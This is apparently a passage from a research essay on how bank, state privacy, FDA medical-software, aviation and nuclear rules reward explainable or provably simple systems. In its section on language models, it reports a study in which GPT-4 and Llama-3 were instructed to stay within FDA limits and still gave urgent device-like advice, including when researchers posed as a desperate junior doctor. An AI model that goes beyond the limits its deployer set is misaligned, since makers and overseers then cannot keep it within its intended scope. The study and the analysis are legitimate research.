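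The complaint is weaker as a description of burden, because neither SR 26-2 nor the November framework is binding. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. But examiners who have a list of sixteen components of control will ask about them, and a bank that cannot answer will have an uncomfortable examination. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who described regulators stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

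Supervision also differs between banks. The OCC wrote its framework for its own examiners, so it doesn't directly benefit or burden state-chartered banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Policy is also unsettled, since federal agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance while state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

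A bank would therefore be unwise to replace its scorecard with a language-model agent merely to avoid SR 26-2. It would give up established practices for a system that examiners are watching closely and whose regulatory treatment may change within a year. Smaller distortions are more plausible. A bank that has already chosen a language model for a task gets no credit under SR 26-2 for making it easier to understand, and a bank choosing between a regression and a few hand-written cut-offs has a modest reason to prefer the cut-offs.

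### What interpretability work saves a bank

Interpretability is more useful for a model that stays in scope, and the 2026 text improves on the 2011 text in this respect. Validators must assess a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and construction suit its purpose, separately from whether its predictions have been accurate so far. In 2011 the agencies expected published research and sound industry practice to support a model's design, theory and logic. They also wanted banks to explain the method in detail and compare it with alternative theories.

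A regression can meet that standard because an analyst can give an economic reason for including each factor and for the direction of its effect. A neural network has no comparable theory behind its individual weights, because training adjusts them to whatever values reduce the error. The bank can justify its choice of training method and data, but that does not explain why the finished network treats a particular mix of debts and missed payments as it does. Under the 2011 guidance, a strict validator could have rejected the network for lack of an explanation.

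In SR 26-2, the agencies accept that examining the theory may suit some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. The bank could now support its network with mechanistic evidence, such as the effect of switching off a group of units. This rewards interpretability work indirectly, by helping a bank use a network that it might otherwise have had to give up and that may make better predictions.

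The wording also lets the bank choose a cheaper option, benchmarking, in which an analyst fits a logistic regression to the same loans and compares its scores with the network's. If the scores mostly agree, the bank has some evidence that the network behaves sensibly, though in 2011 the agencies warned against taking too much comfort from such a match. Benchmarking is also least informative for the borrowers whom a regression misjudges, and they are the reason the bank wants a network. If the regression gives an applicant a 4% risk of default and the network gives 11%, the comparison doesn't show which is right. Later repayment records may show which model was right on average, but an explanation of the network could show why it gave this applicant a higher risk before the bank loses any money.

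The agencies do not define "interpretability measures". A bank could commission a careful mechanistic study, or it could produce a chart with a post-hoc tool such as SHAP. Examiners may be able to tell the difference, but SR 26-2 contains no standard for doing so. A bank that only wants documentation to show examiners therefore has good reason to choose the chart.

Even an excellent explanation would not replace the rest of validation, such as comparing predictions with outcomes and watching for changes in the economy or in the bank's customers. The agencies also do not promise lighter testing for a model that the bank understands well. The sources of inherent risk they name are complexity, assumptions, input quality and data limits. Explaining the loan network does not make it less complex. A proof that higher debt never lowers the predicted risk might help a little more, since it would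 confirm one assumption about the network, but it would not confirm the larger assumption that next year's borrowers will resemble last year's.

The framework for generative AI is looser, yet it comes closer to rewarding explanation. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability, autonomy and the reversibility of actions among the factors that a bank may weigh when it classifies the risk of each use. A bank that could explain its language-model agent might then justify a lower classification and lighter controls. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority takes a similar approach, in which difficulty of explanation can raise a model's risk tier. Few banks could benefit today, because current methods explain only a small part of how language models work.

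The demand for explanations may also reach the firms that sell models to banks. Vendors often keep their code and data secret, but the agencies still regard it as sound practice for a bank to understand a product's conceptual soundness, design and development data. A company such as Equifax, which constrains its network so that it can give reasons for a score, can answer customers who ask for an explanation. A vendor can also spread the cost of one explanation across hundreds of lenders, which no single bank can do.

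### California and Colorado look at the decision

Two states have tried a different approach, in which a system's role in a decision matters more than how it is built. California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), includes rules on automated decision-making technology in its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

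Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* quotes the CPPA's definition, which covers "any technology" that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. The technology does not have to be AI. Because the agency had removed that term from the regulations, one commenter worried that companies would escape the rules by claiming that their algorithms were AI. The CPPA replied that the definition already includes AI when a business uses it to make a significant decision.

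California excludes calculators and spreadsheets, but only if they "do not replace human decisionmaking", according to JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*. If a landlord uses a spreadsheet formula to score applicants on income and rent history and reject everyone below a set score, and nobody reviews the result, the spreadsheet is no longer exempt. In a draft, the CPPA gave the similar example of an employer that uses spreadsheet formulas to decide whom to dismiss, and barred firms from using such tools to circumvent the rules. The National Law Review mentions another example, about promotions, that appeared in an earlier draft but not in the final text, and concludes that even basic rule-based credit scoring can fall within the definition of automated decision-making technology.

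Companies therefore can't avoid California's rules by replacing a network with a formula, as Bryson feared they would in Europe, or by explaining the network. A system can fall outside the state's definition if a person really makes the decision. That person must know how to interpret the output and have the authority to make or change the decision based on their own analysis. A manager who sees only the number 547 has little to analyse, so a clear account of the score could help make the review genuine. But the reviewer only has to understand the output well enough to question it, which requires much less than understanding the network. The landlord may find that an attentive employee costs less than an interpretability project.

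It is unclear how far the definition extends. JD Supra asks whether "replace" applies only where a person used to make the decision, which would exclude decisions a company automated from the start. California's privacy statute also exempts personal information covered by the main federal financial privacy law, so much ordinary lending may fall outside the rules whatever software the bank uses.

Colorado adopted a similar test when it replaced its broad 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems. The governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer.

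The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines the technology as anything that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. A regression and a neural network that produce the same score fit this definition equally well. Because a tool only has to guide or assist a decision, having a human reviewer does not by itself take the tool outside the definition, though it might in California. A tool that hardly affects the decision, however, would fail the test of material influence.

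Colorado also excludes a list of technologies by name, including calculators, databases and firewalls. These exclusions are based on the kind of tool, whereas California's condition depends on what the tool does. They name familiar products rather than ways of building a model. Because the definition expressly includes scores, a lender could hardly claim that its scorecard is a calculator because it adds up points, or a database because it draws on stored records. The attorney general may settle some of these boundaries, since EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that the office must make rules before the law takes effect and has sole power to enforce it. Coverage under New York City's law on hiring tools depends on both how a tool works and how much weight it carries in the decision.

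The Colorado change especially matters to banks. The 2024 law had conditional exemptions for some federally regulated entities, and Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* reports that the legislature removed them, although EPIC finds that many industries remain exempt. A lender covered by the law must disclose its use of the technology and explain adverse outcomes, and a rejected applicant can correct wrong data and, in some cases, ask for human review. The lender must explain a refusal whether it came from a neural network or a hand-written rule. With a rule engine, the lender can usually cite the rule that applied, so the simpler system is cheaper to run under Colorado's law even though the law doesn't exempt it.

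## Does showing its reasons exempt medical software, and do the reasons help?

Congress exempted some medical software from device regulation if, among other conditions, its maker explains the basis for its advice well enough for a doctor or nurse to check it. A trained model can in principle meet this condition, but the explanation can be fairly shallow, and experiments on clinicians give little reason to think explanations protect patients when a model is wrong.

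### The exemption for decision support

If software that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke counts as a "device", the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it and can require the maker to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling it. In December 2016, Congress removed some software from the definition of a device by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The exemption covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals decide how to care for a patient.

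To be exempt, the software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The maker must also intend it to let that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software for decisions about a patient.

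Interpretability work might help only with this last criterion, independent review. The criterion does not depend on whether the software is deterministic, whether people wrote its rules, or whether its developers understand it. A neural network and a hand-written rule engine therefore start out equal, which is not true under the EU AI Act or the US guidance on bank models.

The maker judges for itself whether its product qualifies, because the FDA does not review non-device software before it goes on sale. The government can bring a type of software back under regulation if it finds, after public comment, that serious harm to health is reasonably likely.

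### How the FDA's reading changed

The FDA began with a very strict reading of independent review. It wrote in its 2017 draft guidance, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software*, that users should be able to reach the same recommendation on their own from publicly available sources. Simple rules pass this test easily. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests raising a ventilated patient's oxygen setting by 0.1 when blood oxygen is within a certain range, which a doctor could work out unaided. Nobody can work through a neural network that way, so a trained network would almost certainly have failed, however well its developers understood it. The draft did not discuss machine learning by name, but if a program used an undisclosed algorithm to choose a type of blood-pressure drug, the draft classed it as a device.

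Companies objected to the demand for public sources. According to RAPS's *Industry Raises Concerns with FDA Draft Guidance*, the medical-records company athenahealth argued that the information should be available to the user but need not be public.

The FDA dropped both demands in a second draft in 2019. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019) reports that a developer would instead describe the data behind the algorithm and explain its logic in plain language. The FDA also said that machine learning could qualify if its logic and inputs "were explained and available" to the clinician. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues a Second Draft Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software* concluded that an algorithm's complexity or secrecy mattered less than whether a clinician could independently confirm its output.

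The 2019 draft treated unexplained machine learning according to risk. AGG's *A Very Fine Line* (2019) gives two of the FDA's examples. The agency would have left alone an unexplained algorithm that checks blood tests and weight for signs of a cholesterol problem, but would have regulated one that identifies hospital patients with type 1 diabetes who are at increased risk of heart trouble after surgery. The draft gave makers their clearest incentive to explain a model, because doing so could keep the FDA from regulating software for a serious condition.

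That incentive largely disappeared in the final guidance, which FDA (2022) issued that September. The agency still wanted a plain-language summary of the "logic or methods", and it named AI among the methods a maker might summarise, but it no longer offered leniency for low-risk models that nobody had explained. It also decided that a risk score for a specific disease was a specific diagnostic output, not a recommendation. A risk calculator was therefore a device even if every doctor using it fully understood it. Risk scores are among the most common outputs of the trained models hospitals use.

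The FDA justified this by citing automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion. It argued that users are more likely to uncritically accept a single answer than the first item on a list of options.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, complained that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. The agency replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. The current text, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), still says that a single specific output fails the criterion on recommendations, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington points out that the FDA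 does not define "clinically appropriate".

The FDA also asks for slightly less explanation in the 2026 text. The maker should now summarise the "general approach", which "could include, for example, the logic or methods relied upon". The FDA mentions AI once, as an approach that a maker might summarise, and otherwise addresses unexplained machine learning only in an example about mammograms, so Covington is nearly right to describe the new guidance as silent on AI.

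### What a maker has to show now

The FDA recommends that a maker seeking to meet the criterion on independent review state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. The maker should identify the medical information the software uses and explain why it is relevant. It should also describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. This includes the general approach and the results of clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom the algorithm performs unreliably. It also includes a description of the data, so that doctors can judge whether their own patients resemble the ones in it. For each patient, the software should show relevant information and flag anything missing or unexpected.

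In the mammogram example, software reads a patient's record, including the latest radiology report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA classifies it as a device because the maker has not adequately disclosed what information the software takes from the record, or whether the validation data were independent of the development data. The doctor also cannot see which key variables influenced a recommendation.

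The maker could correct all this without looking inside the model. It could document the inputs and data, and identify the key variables with a post-hoc tool such as SHAP or by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model.

Mechanistic understanding would add a check on whether the displayed reasons are the real ones. Suppose the software lists breast density as the main reason for suggesting an extra scan, but the network has learned to recognise the wording used at one hospital that treated many high-risk patients. A doctor who carefully considers the patient's breast density is then reviewing the wrong basis. Such software arguably does not qualify for the exemption, because Congress asked for a review of "the basis", not of a plausible substitute. But the FDA sets no test for this and does not examine exempt software before sale, so it would not notice a poor explanation or even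 one designed to mislead.

The FDA wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. A maker that did investigate its network might find that it relied on an unfamiliar combination of laboratory values. The maker would then have unwelcome evidence that doctors could not readily assess the basis for the network's recommendations. It could publish research to support using that combination, but that costs much more than producing a chart of key variables.

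The FDA also warns against overloading clinicians with information. A detailed account of a network's internal computations would probably be useless to a doctor with ten minutes for each patient. The maker would have to reduce it to a few sentences, and those sentences might look much like the output of a method that takes less work.

### A risk calculator and its variants

One of the FDA's examples is a calculator that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Suppose it uses logistic regression. For one patient, it starts from a baseline of −3.0 and adds 0.6 for smoking, 0.3 for blood pressure, 0.1 for weight and 0.7 for BNP. The total is −1.3, which the model converts into a risk of 1/(1 + e^1.3), or about 21%. Without BNP's 0.7, the total would be −2.0 and the risk about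 12%, so the software can show the doctor how much the BNP result matters for this patient. The maker of a neural network could get a similar figure by replacing the BNP result with a normal one and running the network again.

The calculator passes the criterion on images and signals because a single laboratory result counts as medical information. It would be a device if it analysed the raw signal from the laboratory instrument. The calculator advises a doctor, who has time to look at the reasons. It falls short only because it gives a single risk figure, so it does not strictly qualify for the exemption that Congress wrote and depends instead on the FDA's decision not to enforce the rules. This protection is less secure because the FDA can change its enforcement policy without new legislation.

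The table shows what happens when the maker changes one feature. The genetic and 24-hour versions are the FDA's examples, and the others follow from its general reading of the criteria.

| Version of the calculator | Result | Deciding point | Could a better explanation change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with reasons shown to a doctor | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | Only one output is clinically appropriate | It already has what it needs |
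| Adds genetic variants with no established relevance | Device | Doctors have no accepted basis for judging the new input | No, though outside research might help |
| Predicts events in the next 24 hours | Device | The doctor has too little time to review the basis | No |
| Adds the waveform from a heart monitor | Device | It analyses a signal | No |
| Gives the same result to a patient | Device | The user is not a health professional | No |
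| Hides its inputs and key variables | Device | The doctor cannot review the basis | Yes |

Even outside research might not make the genetic version exempt. The FDA treats genetic sequences, including files that list a patient's variants, as patterns from a signal acquisition system, so software that analyses such a file is a device even when every variant has a well-established meaning.

### Simple software that remains a device

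Some software that stays regulated is easy to predict. One of the FDA's examples is software that checks readings from a glucose monitor every 30 minutes and notifies a doctor if a patient's blood sugar may be too low. A programmer could write this as a single rule that sends an alert whenever the reading falls below 70. The rule would be deterministic and easy to understand, but the software would still be a device because it analyses a pattern and supports an urgent decision. A calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take before a meal is also a device, even if it uses only arithmetic.

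The exclusion of images and signals matters a lot for AI because most of the AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorised are for radiology. Even if a company fully explained how its network detects tumours in scans, the product would still be a device and need authorisation. The explanation might help persuade the FDA's reviewers or the hospitals that buy the product.

The line between a measurement and a pattern can be hard to draw. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single reading and continuous monitoring. Software can use the average daily step count of a patient with lung disease without becoming a device, but it becomes one if it analyses five successive intervals between heartbeats from a portable monitor.

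The FDA restricts the exemption for software used in urgent decisions because a doctor won't have time to review the software's reasons. In 2026 the agency moved this restriction from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review, where it fits better. National Law Review noticed a leftover reference to the restriction under the old criterion, which the agency removed in its correction of 29 January. The agency still has not said how soon a decision must be made to count as urgent. Its examples suggest that a prediction for the next day is too urgent to qualify, while an estimate of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant is acceptable.

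In 2017 the FDA proposed similar leniency for software that explained its advice to patients. In 2019 it narrowed the proposal to conditions that are not serious. The final guidance of 2022 contained no such policy, and the 2026 text did not restore it. There is a reasonable case for treating patients differently, because they may be unable to judge whether a medical reason is a good one. But as a result, makers of health apps for the public cannot earn this exemption by explaining their apps' advice.

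### Language models and the maker's intention

The exemption depends on what the maker intends the software to do, but a language model may do something else. Weissman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the FDA's criteria for exempt decision support, told the models to stay within them, and then presented scenarios involving either preventive care or a medical emergency. Newer models have since replaced both.

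Both models stayed within the limits on preventive care. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and about half of Llama-3's gave the kind of specific, urgent advice that would make software a device. Also giving the models the FDA's worked examples did not solve the problem. When the researchers posed as a desperate junior doctor, both models gave device-like advice. Much of the advice was medically sound, but it still went beyond the limits. A maker could therefore intend its product to be exempt and be unable to keep it within the exemption through instructions alone.

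A developer can limit what a language model decides. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that UpDoc uses a language model to handle the conversation around a deterministic protocol. That design makes the medical decisions easier to predict without requiring anyone to understand the language model better. The protocol did not exempt UpDoc from device clearance.

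The FDA has not settled how to treat such products. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and stressed that the paper was not guidance and changed no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which generative products are devices. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS published *GenAI*.

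The paper's proposals would reward testing more than explanation. The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors are trained and licensed, in which a product first passes a set of benchmarks and then shows that it works in more realistic settings. Innolitics lists ten areas for the benchmarks, all concerning behaviour. To test reliability, for example, testers would repeat a question, rephrase it or reorder the information and see whether the answer changes. The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A developer that could explain its model's internal computations would face the same tests as one that couldn't.

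The FDA is also considering a voluntary file in which the developer of an underlying model could confidentially describe the model's architecture, training data and known failures in healthcare. Makers of medical products could refer to that file in their own applications. Interpretability findings might fit in the file, but the FDA would still judge the finished product.

### Do clinicians use the reasons?

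The exemption assumes that clinicians who can see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when those reasons are bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested something close to this in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. In some cases they also saw a model's prediction. For about half the participants, the prediction came with an explanation, a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

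The researchers had deliberately biased some of the predictions. One model tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, which should have alerted an attentive doctor.

Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added or took away.

| Prediction shown | Without explanation | With explanation |
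|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, which may be one reason they missed the warning signs.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to the exemption, because software that analyses X-rays can never qualify and a heatmap gives much less information than the FDA recommends. A doctor who had also read that the model performed badly in patients over 80 might have been more careful. The participants were also judging written cases and could not examine real patients.

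Later experiments suggest the problem is harder to fix. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the relevant part of the image highlighted, while others saw a comparison with similar past cases. Highlighting made correct advice more persuasive, and physicians who saw it were right 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw comparisons. But it gave no protection when the advice was wrong. Physicians who saw highlighting were then right only 23.6% of the time, against 26.1% for those who saw comparisons.

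Two studies used reasons more like those an exempt product would show. In *Comparison of SHAP and Clinician Friendly Explanations Reveals Effects on Clinical Decision Behaviour* (2025), Hur and colleagues asked 63 doctors to decide how much blood to order for surgical patients, before and after seeing a model's advice. They measured how far the doctors moved towards that advice. A doctor who planned to order two units, was advised to order four and settled on three would score (3 − 2)/(4 − 2), or 0.5. The average score was 0.50 when doctors saw only the advice, 0.61 when they also saw a SHAP chart, and 0.73 when the chart came with a written clinical explanation.

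That result would please a maker, and it would benefit patients whenever the model was right. But Congress wanted doctors to avoid relying primarily on the software, and here the better explanation made them rely on it more. Explanations don't always have this effect. *Quantifying the Impact of AI Recommendations with Explanations on Prescription Decision Making* (Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) studied 86 intensive-care doctors and found that an AI suggestion with a simple explanation influenced them no more than the suggestion alone.

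Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All could consult a language model's written suggestions, but the researchers planted errors in one group's suggestions for half the cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other. The suggestions were in plain language and the doctors were free to reject them, which is roughly the situation the exemption is meant for.

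None of these experiments tested the full set of information the FDA recommends, which includes study results and a description of the training data. The full set might work better, but no trial described here shows that it does. The FDA has based its policy on an assumption it does not generally require makers to test. It says only that developers may in some cases need usability testing to check whether users can review the basis for the software's recommendations.

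### The case against rewarding explanations

Several researchers had argued before these trials that regulators should stop giving explanations so much weight. *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic et al., 2021) distinguished models that people can understand directly from opaque models that come with a separate explanation. That explanation usually comes from a simpler program that approximates the opaque model's outputs. The paper called the result "ersatz understanding". The opaque model still makes the prediction, so the explanation may reveal little about the causes of that model's mistakes.

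Babic and colleagues added that such explanations can be unstable, with two nearly identical patients receiving quite different reasons. Developers may also give up accuracy if regulators insist on explanations. The researchers wanted the FDA to focus on safety and effectiveness, and to consider requiring clinical trials for more AI products.

*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi et al., 2021) reached a similar conclusion. A heatmap shows which part of an image a model relied on, but not what it detected there. If the map highlights part of a lung, the model may have detected an infection or the edge of the heart, and a doctor will tend to assume it detected what a doctor would have. The paper recommended thorough validation as a more dependable safeguard. Medicine already uses drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands,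 such as acetaminophen, because trials have shown that they work.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agreed that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, but concluded that developers should use models that people can understand directly. She disputed that such models are usually less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age or blood pressure. The decision-support exemption suits these models well, since a maker can show a doctor the actual calculation.

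Another reply is that explanations can help people other than the doctor at the bedside. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model that people could read had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients could have died. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers chose not to use it because it might have contained the same mistake, or others that nobody could see.

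Ordinary validation on past patients would not have revealed this fault, because the prediction was correct for them. That is a strong argument for interpretability work during development. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanation methods can help developers find faults, so the disagreement is only about whether reasons shown to a clinician can replace a regulator's review of the evidence.

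The critics have the stronger argument here. The FDA recommends that makers of exempt software disclose validation results, but it leaves busy clinicians to judge whether those results are any good. This is tolerable for a long-term risk calculator built on familiar measurements, because a doctor can spot a wrongly recorded smoking history and a mandatory trial might cost more than the product could earn. It would be a poor way to supervise a network whose errors are hard to see. The exemption also does little to encourage investigations like the one that found the asthma problem, because a developer can qualify without doing one.

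### Updating a model after clearance

If a product is a device, its maker normally has to file a new application with the FDA for any significant change after clearance. Retraining can alter a model's performance, so a company that wanted to update its model every few months could spend much of its time on applications.

In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. Covington reports that the first plans emerged as early as 2020. Congress did not authorise them until December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI in December 2024.

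The maker of the 24-hour heart calculator, for example, might propose to retrain it each year on new patients. It could promise to release an update only if the model ranks patients by risk at least as accurately as before and does not become noticeably worse for women or older people, and otherwise to keep the old version in use. The plan could not cover a change outside the device's intended use, so the company could not rely on the plan to start selling the calculator directly to patients.

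A company earns this valuable form of certification credit with tests, and the FDA does not require anyone to know how the retrained model works. Retraining may also change the model's internal computations while leaving its test results much the same, so an earlier mechanistic explanation may no longer be correct. A company that wants to keep its explanation up to date has to pay for the work again after each update, and it gets no additional freedom under the plan for doing so.

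Advance planning is harder for generative products because another company may control the underlying model and change it with little warning. In its August discussion paper, the FDA asked how makers should detect and respond to such changes. According to Innolitics, makers could repeat the original benchmarks after a change, under a plan the FDA has already approved.

The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) observes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. If it did, a company could sell a poorly understood model sooner by paying for continuous testing, and would have less need to learn how the model works beforehand.

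## How do aviation, nuclear and industrial safety rules treat simple or proven systems?

Makers of aircraft and nuclear equipment can also qualify for lighter requirements by showing how a device will behave, but unlike makers of exempt medical software, they must convince a regulator before anyone relies on the device. These rules depend largely on what people can show about the finished device, so in principle they reward understanding. However, full relief usually requires testing every possible case, which is feasible only for very small devices. Makers of larger systems gain more from certification credit, for example when a proof replaces particular tests.

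### Simple hardware in aircraft

DO-254 is the main standard for electronic hardware in aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2000, and US and European aviation authorities accept it as a way to meet their rules. DO-254 classifies a hardware item as "simple" only if tests and analysis can establish that it works correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions, with no anomalous behaviour, and classifies all other items as "complex".

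Suppose a chip lights a warning lamp when at least two of three sensors report an open door. The sensors can produce eight combinations, and an engineer can check them all in a few minutes. The maker must still verify the chip and keep track of its versions, but can skip most of the paperwork on the design process. A chip that filters radar returns has too many possible inputs to check them all, so its maker has to document the requirements, design decisions and checks at each stage.

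A maker cannot avoid the complex category by dividing a chip into simple parts, because an item built entirely from simple items may itself be complex. According to a common account in the industry, the standard was partly a response to firms moving functions from software into programmable chips because the rules for software were stricter. Bryson feared a similar switch under a narrow definition of AI.

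### Testing away a failure in a nuclear plant

A reactor's protection system has several redundant divisions, each able to detect danger and signal for a shutdown. If a sensor fails in one division, the others still work. But if they all run the same software, one hidden defect can disable them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. According to *Technical Basis for Evaluating Software-Related Common-Cause Failures* (Muhlheim and Wood, 2016), 38 of about 100 operating US plants reported potential or actual failures of this kind in their digital systems in the two decades to 2016.

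The usual defence against common-cause failure is diversity, which means adding a second system that works differently and is unlikely to share the first one's defect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also lets an applicant use testing to remove a possible common-cause failure from further analysis. The applicant then does not have to study how the plant would cope with that failure, and may not have to build a diverse backup for it. The current criteria are in Revision 9 of *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the NRC's guidance for its reviewers. Applicants do not have to follow it but must identify and justify any departures.

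The NRC has changed the criterion for testing several times. The three versions in the table come, in order, from its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2012), a draft of *BTP 7-19* (2015), and *BTP 7-19* (2021).

| Revision | What testing has to cover | Other ways to remove the failure from analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (July 2012) | Every combination of inputs and every sequence of device states, in a "sufficiently simple" system | Diversity |
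| 7 (draft, August 2015) | The same | Diversity |
| 8 (January 2021) | Tests "may include" every combination and sequence of inputs, every logic path and every change of mode | Diversity, NRC-approved alternatives, or a qualitative assessment for less important systems |
| 9 (May 2024) | Tests "should include" the same list | Diversity, alternatives with a sufficient technical basis, or a qualitative assessment for less important systems |

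In 2012 the NRC treated testability as an attribute of the design, and a device qualified only if it was "100% tested". In 2021 the agency described the evidence in more detail and exempted unused inputs that the system can force into a safe state. Its use of "may" also left applicants some room to argue for less than complete testing. Revision 9 removed much of that room by changing "may" to "should", although reviewers still judge testing methods case by case.

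The NRC relaxed its position on alternatives instead. Under Revision 8, an alternative method needed the agency's approval, beforehand or as part of the application. Revision 9 gives reviewers criteria for judging a new approach. The applicant must identify the weaknesses that could lead to a common-cause failure, explain how the approach deals with them, and show how it will demonstrate that the approach works. An applicant that uses a hazard analysis to find the weaknesses must show that the analysis is "sufficiently correct and complete".

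An engineer who thoroughly understood a device could use that knowledge here, but the standard of proof was controversial. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, complained that a draft demand for independent confirmation of the analysis went beyond reasonable assurance. The NRC staff replied in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* that diversity is necessary because nobody can ensure that a design is completely free of common-cause failures. An applicant who wants less diversity therefore has to justify its confidence in the design.

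The agency's example of an alternative is a watchdog timer, a separate device that can put equipment into a safe state without relying on the main software. It does not require much understanding, so an applicant who can install one has less reason to pay for a deep analysis of the main software. NRC guidance also lists "predictable real-time (deterministic) processing" among the features that contribute to a plant's defences, but determinism alone does not remove a failure from analysis.

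### The arithmetic of testing everything

Each additional on/off input doubles the number of cases to test, so 16 inputs give 2¹⁶ combinations. Each bit of memory also doubles the number, because a device may respond differently to the same input depending on what it has stored. Eight bits of memory can hold 256 states, so testers need 256 times as many cases.

| What the tests must cover | Number of cases | Time at a million tests a second |
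|---|---|---|
| 16 on/off inputs | 65,536 | Less than a tenth of a second |
| 16 on/off inputs and 8 bits of memory | About 16.8 million | 17 seconds |
| 36 on/off conditions | About 69 billion | 19 hours |
| Two 32-bit inputs | About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Some 585,000 years |

The second row assumes that testers can set the memory to any state and read it afterwards. They then need to check each pair of state and input only once, because any longer sequence is a chain of steps they have already checked. If they can't access the memory, they have to test whole sequences of inputs. Three successive 16-bit inputs give 2⁴⁸ possible sequences, which would take about nine years to test.

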